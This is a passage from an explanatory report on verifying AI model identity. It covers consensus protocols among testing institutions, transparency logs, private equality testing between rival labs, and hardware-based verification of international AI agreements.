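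If the protocol stops after too few rounds, honest parties can reach different conclusions. Suppose the developer and laboratory D are both dishonest, so f = 2, but the protocol stops after two rounds. In round 1, the developer sends digest X to A, B and C, and secretly gives D a signed copy of a different digest, Y. In round 2, D adds its signature to Y and sends it to A alone. Y now has the two signatures required in that round, so A has seen two valid digests and concludes that the developer is faulty. B and C have seen only X, so they adopt it.

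A third round would let A pass Y on to B and C. D can't repeat the trick in round 3, because Y would then need three signatures, and there are only two liars. The third would have to come from an honest laboratory, which would have sent Y to everyone. As Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains, whether a message is valid depends partly on when it arrives. Dolev and Strong also proved that if at least two parties are honest, no protocol can guarantee agreement in f rounds or fewer, even if the faulty parties only fail to pass messages on.

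The protocol needs a known limit on how long messages take. If each round lasts a day, tolerating two liars takes three days. A laboratory that loses its connection for a day can miss a digest that the others have seen and may then reach a different conclusion, so the group has to count it among the f faulty parties the protocol can tolerate.

Tolerating any number of liars also doesn't ensure that an outsider can learn what the honest laboratories decided. If four of five laboratories lie, agreement among the honest ones is trivial because there is only one. A regulator who asks all five what they decided would get four false answers and one true one. To learn the true answer by counting replies, the regulator needs an honest majority, which means n must be at least 2f + 1, where n is the number of laboratories and f is the number that lie.

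### Agreement when messages may be late

Institutions on different continents can't easily guarantee that every message will arrive within a day. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol that prevents honest members from finalising conflicting entries, however late messages arrive. It needs n = 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, even though it uses signatures.

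A member can't tell a dishonest member who stays silent from an honest one with a slow connection. Since up to f of the n members may be dishonest and never answer, the group has to be able to proceed after hearing from n − f. But the silent members may all be honest, and f of those who answered may be lying. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which have to outnumber the f false ones, so n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

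One member, the primary, proposes that entry 43 has digest X. The other members tell one another that they have accepted the proposal, and each accepts only one digest per entry number from a given primary. When a member has received enough messages to show that 2f + 1 members support X, including itself and the primary, it tells everyone that it is ready to commit. When it has 2f + 1 of these commit messages, it treats the entry as final. If the primary seems to have failed, the members replace it with the next one in a fixed order. The extra round of commit messages ensures that entries that are already final survive the change.

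The number 2f + 1 guarantees that any two deciding groups, or quorums, have an honest member in common. Two quorums of that size, drawn from 3f + 1 members, share at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

members. At most f of these are liars, so at least one is honest, and an honest member won't support both X and Y. With four members and one possible liar, any two groups of three share at least two members. A simple majority doesn't give this protection. It is enough when machines merely stop, but two groups of three drawn from five may share only one member, who could be the liar and sign for both sides.

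Long delays can still stop the group from making progress, but Castro and Liskov think any real system is likely to meet the timing requirement for progress if its network faults eventually get repaired. In their tests, a file system that used the protocol was 3% slower than an ordinary one. Laboratories that update a model once a week would hardly notice a much larger slowdown.

The bound on f is meaningful only if members fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend that each member run a different implementation of the software on a different operating system, with its own administrator and password. Four institutions that rent servers from the same cloud company, or run the same hashing program from the developer, could all be deceived at once.

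### Transparency logs

A handful of laboratories can message one another, but a model's thousands of customers can't, so they need a transparency log to check that they have all received the same information. The log is a public list of statements, such as "version 3 has digest X", and its operator can add entries but not change or remove them. The operator stores the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs a summary, called a checkpoint, of the tree's current size and root.

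An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. It works the same way as the proof for a single piece of a weight file.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Suppose a log has four entries and the root r₄. The operator adds two more, e and f. In the usual tree layout, the new root is

r₆ = H(r₄ ‖ H(e′ ‖ f′))

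where e′ and f′ are the digests of the new entries. A customer who saved r₄ needs only the digest H(e′ ‖ f′) to check that r₆ extends it. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the old root would no longer fit. At other sizes the proof takes a few more digests, but it stays short.

Inclusion and consistency proofs don't prevent a split view, in which the operator keeps two logs and shows each to different people. Both logs only grow, so both pass all of these checks. The operator then has to keep the two audiences apart permanently, because no later checkpoint can be consistent with both histories. As soon as someone from one audience compares checkpoints with someone from the other, the operator's signatures prove the split.

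Users can compare checkpoints among themselves, which engineers call gossip, but this may reveal a split only after people have relied on the false log. Witnesses can prevent that damage. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last checkpoint it signed and, according to Transparency.dev, signs a new one only after verifying that it is consistent with the old. If a customer's software requires signatures from enough witnesses, the operator can't get a second history accepted without their help. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which applies the idea to hardware tests, notes that this protection fails if the witnesses collude.

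Witnessing takes little work because a witness doesn't check whether the entries are true. A developer can log a false digest, or log both X and Y as version 3, and every witness will still sign. Because the log is public, everyone can see both entries, but someone still has to read it and object. Customers' software also needs a rule for such conflicts, such as rejecting any version number that appears twice.

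### Three logs in use

Certificate Transparency is the model for most later logs. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certificate authority, but a careless or dishonest authority can issue a site's certificate to the wrong person. Certificate Transparency requires the certificates that authorities issue to appear in public logs, where a site's owner can find any they didn't request.

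Browsers, however, have mostly relied on a log's signed promise to include a certificate. The log gives this promise to the certificate authority, and the browser checks it. According to Sachde, browsers don't check that every certificate they see is in the log, but they require promises from two logs, which protects users unless the two operators collude. Valsorda, an engineer who works on newer logs, says these logs require the user's software to check an inclusion proof and protect better against split views. A log of AI models should do the same, since it would have far fewer entries than there are websites.

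Sigstore's public log of signatures is meant to expose an insider who signs a model in the company's name without permission. The log doesn't prevent the signing, but the company can spot the signature if it watches the log for its own name. Sigstore proposes storing the inclusion proof with the model so that users can still check it after the short-lived signing certificate expires. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* points out that the log isn't secure unless outsiders continuously monitor and witness it.

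Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for iPhones and Macs on Apple's servers, combines hardware attestation with an append-only log where Apple publishes the measurement of all the code on these servers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurement appears in the log can read it. If a provider attested ten machines and secretly ran a thousand others, devices wouldn't send the others any data.

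Apple also makes it hard to single out a user. An outside company relays requests to hide the user's IP address, and the part of Apple's system that chooses a server doesn't know whose request it is. So an attacker targeting one person would need to compromise many servers, which someone would be more likely to notice.

Researchers can download the software behind each entry and verify that the log is consistent with tools that Apple describes in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a harmful version could run for weeks before an outsider examined it. A consistency check covers only the copy of the log that the researcher receives, so someone has to compare that copy with what users' devices receive to detect a split view.

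In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026), so it had to rely on machines it didn't make or run. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a separate append-only record of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) notes that an attacker who compromises only one of them, whether Intel, NVIDIA or Google, can't break the chain of verification. Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept, though outsiders can discover a bad decision through the public log.

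### When a blockchain helps

A blockchain is a public log that a large group of computers maintains through a consensus protocol, usually one that strangers can join. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists its advantages as correct execution, high availability and, in principle, resistance to censorship. Bitcoin, for example, has had no major outage for well over a decade, although other blockchains have had several. Blockchains don't keep data secret by default.

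A few institutions that know one another gain little from a blockchain, because they can sign entries themselves and know whom to call when a signature is missing. A blockchain becomes more useful if the parties can't agree on who should run the log, if anyone must be able to join, or if a government might force the operator to delete an entry. It can also hold a deposit that a provider loses automatically if someone submits two conflicting statements signed by that provider.

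Institutions can also use a blockchain as a witness by regularly publishing their log's root on it. The root takes only 32 bytes, and people who would never contact one another can check their copies against it. But a customer who looks up the root through only one company's website must trust that company not to show different customers different roots.

Recording a digest on a blockchain doesn't make the digest correct. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about oracles, services that bring outside data to a blockchain. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that the report is accurate.

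### A design for five institutions

Suppose five institutions, A to E, are testing a developer's model and don't fully trust the developer or each other. They each receive the files and are willing to show one another the digests. Before the first test, their representatives meet, exchange public keys and sign a list of the five members. Each institution also obtains its hashing program independently. An update then works as follows:

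1. The developer signs entry 43 and sends it to all five with the files. The entry contains the digests of the weights and the safety configuration, and the digest of entry 42.
2. Each institution hashes its own files. Within 24 hours, it sends the other four a copy of the developer's signed entry and its own signed result.
3. Each institution signs an approval if its files match the entry and it has seen no conflicting entry from the developer. If it has seen two conflicting entries numbered 43, it signs a rejection. It may sign only one decision for each entry number.
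4. The entry becomes final when four institutions have approved the same version, and void when four have rejected it. The members publish the result with the four signatures, and outsiders check these against the list of members.

The choice of four signatures is a compromise between safety and speed:

| Signatures required | Members that any two deciding groups must share | Liars who still can't finalise two versions | Silent members the group can do without |
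|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

If an update needed only three of the five members' signatures, a single liar could sign update X with A and B, and update Y with C and D. Requiring all five would be safest, but any member could block an urgent repair by refusing to sign. Requiring four lets the group continue with one member missing. Two liars could still block an update, but they couldn't make the honest members accept different updates.

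A mismatch can have several causes. If A and B received X while C, D and E received Y, step 2 gives everyone both signed entries. All five reject entry 43 and publish the developer's conflicting statements. They go back to entry 42, or stop testing if they no longer trust the developer. If all the signed entries agree and only E's files differ, E may have a damaged download or the developer may have sent it something else. The other four can finalise the entry while E fetches the files from another member and keeps the mismatched copy for investigation. E shouldn't contribute test results for entry 43 until its files match.

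The record should have a separate label for an institution that doesn't answer. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for evidence about AI decisions, distinguishes a check that failed from one that nobody could carry out, and never counts a missing check as a pass. If E doesn't answer, the published record should therefore show four matches and one institution unchecked. If two institutions don't answer, entry 43 isn't final and the others stay on entry 42. If the developer deliberately leaves E out, E will still receive the signed entry from the other four.

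The members may also reach a stalemate. For instance, three may approve entry 43 before a late message reveals a conflict to the other two, who reject it. Castro and Liskov's protocol could resolve this automatically, but five institutions can also meet and ask the developer for entry 44. That entry should state the complete configuration, so that it applies whether or not a late signature makes entry 43 final.

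### Testing the design

Collusion is dangerous once three members take part. If C, D and E conspire with the developer, they can approve X with A and Y with B. They must also stop A and B from exchanging messages directly, since step 2 would otherwise reveal both versions. If A and B later compare records, they will find that C, D and E each signed two decisions for entry 43, which proves their guilt to any outsider.

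A smaller conspiracy can still weaken the check. An institution could copy the developer's digest and sign it without hashing the files or even having them. If two members did this, at least two others would still have honestly checked any final entry. Possession tests might not expose such a member, since the developer could supply the answers.

If the developer could create fake members, it could defeat the signature rule. Anyone can generate a thousand keys in a second, so the number of keys doesn't show how many organisations hold them. *AIREP* treats a witness as independent only if it has a distinct identity and a different key, and the verifier's own rules accept it as independent of the party it checks. The five institutions should require four signatures to change the member list, and publish every change. They should also check who funds and owns each member, because if the developer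 funded D and E, it would need only one more member to control three.

The design doesn't protect against a developer who gives all five institutions the same wrong file. Their digests match, they sign honestly, the entry becomes final, and the customers get a different model. Adding more institutions, witnesses or a blockchain wouldn't help, because all of them would confirm the same digest.

To detect this, the institutions have to compare the final entry with the service that customers use. The developer could attest its public servers, and customers' software could refuse to connect to any server whose weights and safety configuration don't match an entry with four signatures, as Apple's devices do with servers that aren't in Apple's log. If the attestation held, the developer would have to serve the public the same file it had given the institutions. Without attestation, the institutions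 would have to rely on query tests, which might miss small changes.

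## How can rivals verify models they will not show each other?

The five institutions in that design all had the model's files and were willing to exchange digests. Rivals may refuse to share files or digests. Suppose competing laboratories A and B both license a secret model from a third company. They want to check that they have the same version before pooling their safety results, but if the versions differ, neither wants the other to learn anything about its version.

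Two rival states have a harder task when each has built its own model, both have agreed to deploy only models that pass certain safety tests, and neither will show the other its weights. Each state has to show that the model it runs is the one that passed. Comparing the two models would be pointless, because everyone knows they differ.

### What a plain digest gives away

If A and B send each other ordinary digests, neither can reconstruct the other's weights, but each learns more than whether the models match. If a file later turns up on a criminal forum, B can hash it and compare the result with A's digest to find out whether it is A's model. A thief who had the digest could use it to convince a buyer that a stolen copy was genuine. B could also hash open models, and might discover that A's secret model is an unmodified download. If A sends a new digest after each update, B learns how often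 A updates.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that specifying a model version precisely could reveal details of its architecture or later training. They describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

The order of the exchange matters too. If A sends its digest first, B can send back a copy, and the two will match no matter what B is running.

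### Commit, then reveal

A and B can prevent copying by committing to their answers before either sees the other's:

1. They agree on which files to hash, in what form, and on a number that identifies this exchange.
2. A picks a long random number r and sends B the commitment H("A" ‖ exchange number ‖ r ‖ A's digest).
3. B does the same with its own name, random number and digest.
4. Once each has the other's commitment, they reveal their random numbers and digests.
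5. Each recomputes the other's commitment to confirm that nothing has changed, then compares the digests.

Without the names, B could send A's commitment back as its own, wait for A to reveal the contents, and then repeat them.

B can still refuse to reveal its digest after A has revealed its own. If they have agreed that a refusal counts as a mismatch, B can't claim a match, but it has still learned A's digest. B might also have obtained the digest earlier, perhaps from one of A's employees, so A should add a possession test. Neither precaution hides the digests, so if the models differ, each laboratory keeps a permanent way to recognise the other's model.

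### Testing for equality and nothing else

With private equality testing, the parties learn whether their digests match and nothing else. Cryptographers also call this the socialist millionaires' problem, after two millionaires who want to find out whether they are equally rich without revealing their wealth.

One method uses powers of numbers modulo a large prime. Computing a power is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the exponent from the result.

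1. A and B convert their digests into numbers x and y by an agreed rule.
2. A picks a secret exponent a and sends x^a. B picks a secret exponent b and sends y^b.
3. A raises B's number to the power a, which gives y^(ab). B raises A's number to the power b, which gives x^(ab).
4. They compare the two results by commit-then-reveal, so that neither can copy the other.

The results match only if x = y. Suppose the parties use the tiny prime 23, x and y are both 4, a = 3, and b = 5. Then A sends 18, B sends 12, and both compute 3. If y is 9 instead, B sends 8, and A computes 6 while B still computes 3.

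With a prime hundreds of digits long, A can't recover y from B's messages, and it can't test a guess about y without b. If B keeps b secret, A's record of the exchange won't help it recognise B's weights even if they leak years later.

A dishonest party can defeat this basic version. B could send the number 1, which stays 1 whatever power A raises it to, and then announce 1 as its own result. A must therefore reject 1, and full protocols also make each side prove that it followed the steps.

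Even a perfect protocol lets each party test one guess about the other's model per run. If B has bought a file that might be A's stolen model, it can enter that file's digest, and a match would confirm that the file is A's model. The parties should therefore limit the number of runs. A mismatch would not show how much the models differ, because changing one weight gives the same result as using an entirely different model.

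Each state can use similar tools on its own records. When inspectors test a state's model, the state publishes a salted commitment to the weights. If trusted equipment later measures the running model and produces a second commitment, the state can prove in zero knowledge that both contain the same digest. Producing a trustworthy second commitment is much harder than proving that the two match.

### Why matching records are not enough

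A match doesn't show which model a rival's servers run, or whether another model is running in a building that inspectors don't know about. Customers can query a model that a company sells, but a secret military model may have no outside users.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, divide the problem into four claims that a verifier has to check:

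- The declared models and outputs were produced in the way the state declared.
- Those models, data and code follow the agreed rules, for instance by passing a required test.
- The declared computing clusters aren't doing large amounts of undeclared work.
- There are no large undeclared clusters.

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of the four claims is easiest to fake, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of catching it on that claim. Comparing digests helps with the first claim and makes test results under the second usable, but it provides no evidence about the other two.

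### Proof of the same model

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how a state could prove that it trained, tested and deployed the same model. They rate three methods:

| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and implement |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the weights and code inside a TEE each time, and compare the signed digests | Medium | 1–4 years |
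| Keep a signed record of every change to the model | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Repeat the evaluations on the deployed model | Medium | Under 1 year |

A verifier would link the digests to training by rerunning parts of it and comparing the digest at the end of training with that of the deployed weights. The signed record of changes could also show that a released model differs only slightly from the tested one. An agreement could then limit how much a developer changes a model between outside testing and release.

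Repeating the evaluations is the quickest method but probably the least useful between states, which may never open their best models to outsiders. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an evaluator could use the account of one of the developer's employees, so that the developer would handle the evaluator's queries like any others.

A "medium" rating means that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. All the estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

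For the TEE method, existing chipmakers would build the equipment and an outside inspector would compare the digests. The inspector would have to trust that nobody had extracted the chip's private key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand attack by a state. They argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could watch the evaluations in person, or both sides could use a data centre they trust, which might take one to six years to set up. They also mention that one side could steal the other's model through cyber espionage and evaluate it.

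### Why one country's chips may not satisfy another

Chinese inspectors who receive an attestation from an American chip must trust that its maker has no spare signing key and hasn't built in a hidden function for the American government. American inspectors would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. The summary of *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations generated inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state.

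Opening a chip and inspecting it wouldn't prove that it is secure. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes an attack in which researchers hid malicious behaviour by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Accidental flaws are also common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies.

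The verifier can use separate equipment that is simple enough for both sides to inspect, or each side can bring its own equipment and the two can compare results. Baker and colleagues rely mostly on joint inspection, and Cankaya mostly on duplicate equipment.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. In principle, a complete version of any one of them could check all four claims:

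| Layer | Who builds or runs it | Who may inspect it | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chipmaker | The verifier, with access to designs and samples | The chip's design, supply chain and resistance to tampering |
| Network taps | Makers that both sides oversee | Both sides | That inspection would reveal hidden functions |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Makers that both sides oversee | Both sides | That the readings leave little room for hidden work |
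| Whistleblower programmes | The verifier, with the monitored state's cooperation | Not applicable | That somebody would speak up |
| Staff interviews | The verifier | Not applicable | That staff couldn't all lie convincingly |
| Intelligence agencies | Each state | Only that state | Its own agencies |

A network tap copies data passing between machines, and the verifier checks whether a random sample of that data fits the work the monitored state declared. Both sides would agree on a single tap design, as simple as possible and preferably open source. The monitored state would scan the taps and take some apart to make sure they weren't built for spying, and the verifier would regularly check their seals for tampering. Taps on every connection between AI chips would reveal the most, but engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Taps further from the chips are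 easier to install but miss more.

Physical sensors are less precise. The verifier compares the total computation the state declared with the amount estimated from power readings. With a 5% margin of error, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. The verifier also reruns random parts of the declared work, which requires computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and operate these computers, while the monitored state controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave.

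To find undeclared clusters, inspectors would track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. People who work on a secret project could also reveal it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting everyone who built the data centres. A state could hide a data centre under water, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and an employee could reveal the project. Such leaks will become less likely if AI systems take over more of the work.

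Baker and colleagues limit their scope to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. This leaves a serious gap in verifying model identity, because a state could copy an approved model, remove its safeguards and run it on a few hundred chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments of a powerful model may be dangerous, and think that only the on-chip features and network taps might detect them.

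### Cankaya's design with duplicated equipment

Cankaya recommends giving up on digital chips that two rival states would both trust. In his working draft, he assumes that a government and all its companies may conspire to cheat, and that the other side wants to steal their secrets. He also assumes that a cheater wants to avoid being caught, so inspections need only make the risk of detection outweigh the expected gain.

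The verifier installs network taps on the links between groups of AI servers and the outside world. Each tap hashes all the traffic that passes and sends out only the hashes. The taps have no software and can't be reprogrammed. The monitored state keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to each piece of work.

The state also has to make sure the verifier's tap isn't sending secrets along with the hashes. An optical splitter gives the state a copy of everything that leaves the tap, and the state compares it with hashes recomputed from its own data. The light pulses could still carry a hidden message in their timing or colour, so the state converts the signal to electricity and back into fresh light before passing it on. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which can check that the state hasn't altered the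 hashes.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the state has to produce the data behind them. The data goes into an isolated room inside the state's own facility, with three sets of computers that have different suppliers and software. The state trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the model exactly as Cankaya's earlier work describes, and checks that the model is on the approved list. If all three sets agree, the room releases a minimal result, such as the hashes it checked. If they disagree, it releases nothing and the parties investigate.

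Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips that the verifier may not trust. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer gives such a chip the inputs but not the output that the state claimed, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

Each side builds its own computers and doesn't have to trust the other's. Both sides do have to trust the optical splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, which contain no digital logic. The simplest splitter is two fused glass fibres, so inspectors can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory. The design relies on guards and cameras as well as seals to protect the equipment.

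Cankaya also considers replacing the isolated room with zero-knowledge proofs, and calculates that 100 GPUs could check about 11,000 requests a day, out of the 17 billion handled by a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. If every check passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, which could still mean nearly 5 million requests a day. The calculation uses a 2024 proof system and a model with 13 billion parameters. FlashProve's reported speed would allow roughly 80 times as many proofs per GPU on a much larger model, though only for its whole-number version.

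### The comparison with nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors have long faced a similar problem, because a state can't let them examine a warhead's design. Researchers developed "information barriers" that measure a warhead's radiation and analyse the result in isolation. Like private equality testing, they are meant to reveal only a yes-or-no answer, in this case whether the warhead passed. Cankaya cites two such systems, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents for the isolated room.

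According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for nuclear verification, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Rerunning a language model takes far more computation than checking a radiation measurement. The difficulty of building hardware that both sides trust is Cankaya's main reason for duplicating the computers instead of asking rivals to trust the same one.

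Models also differ from warheads in ways that make counting models useless. A state can copy its weights in hours and store them on a few disks, so confirming that one copy is the approved model doesn't show how many others exist. Developers may change a model every week, while a warhead can stay the same for years. A warhead also contains unusual nuclear material, whereas the same AI chips can run an approved model, a forbidden one or a weather forecast. Chips are a better counterpart to nuclear material than weights are, since they are scarce physical objects that inspectors can count, although counting them doesn't show what they are running.

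Exact comparison is easier with models, since two measurements of the same warhead will differ slightly and two copies of a file won't.

### Cost, spying and hidden machines

Cankaya's target is for verification to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Fitting equipment to existing machines should at least be cheaper than replacing them. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A tap or sensor on every chip would still require millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

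Governments will worry more about espionage, since the equipment would sit beside some of their most valuable secrets. Cankaya argues that the monitored state can inspect everything that leaves the isolated room. But a verifier's device could still leak one bit by giving a deliberately wrong answer that causes a disagreement, so the parties would have to limit the number of faults. Cankaya accepts that leaking even a few bits could matter. Each additional room adds a place where secrets might escape, but a single shared room would require moving the secrets to it.

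A state that declares its data centres also shows a rival where to aim its missiles. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk.

A state might try to hide work inside a monitored building by sending data past the taps over radio or power lines. Cankaya recommends filters and jamming to keep such channels below a few kilobits per second, because blocking them completely would be much harder. The verifier could also fill the memory of a group of servers with random data and demand random pieces of it at short notice. A second model would leave too little room for the data. Fetching the missing pieces from another server would take one or two microseconds, versus at most 0.2 microseconds from local memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably detect this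 difference.

None of this equipment would detect a secret data centre elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for buildings, because only a few factories make advanced chips, while many small sites can train a model together. Tracking chips seems the better approach, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips already sold would be a challenge. A state that hid enough of them before an agreement might keep an undeclared model running for years, unless an insider or an intelligence agency exposed it.

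The verifier also has to decide what a failed check means. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya warns that treating every error as a violation would soon destroy an agreement, while excusing every error would let cheaters pass off violations as faults. He proposes testing the equipment for typical faults beforehand and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations. He leaves the details open, and negotiating them may be as hard as building the equipment.

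Much of the hardware doesn't exist yet. Cankaya describes his design as still at the planning stage, and nobody has built the fixed-circuit, tamper-resistant traffic filter it needs. In response to similar concerns, Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, and call for more research, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the equipment. Cryptography might remove some of the need for trusted chips. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) lists 13 unsolved problems and estimates that a deployable proof of concept for checking training would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed verification chips.

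Baker and colleagues mention a pilot that appears to be the closest thing to a field trial. In it, the UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run private safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. The participants wanted the pilot to work, and none was a rival state trying to cheat or steal the model.
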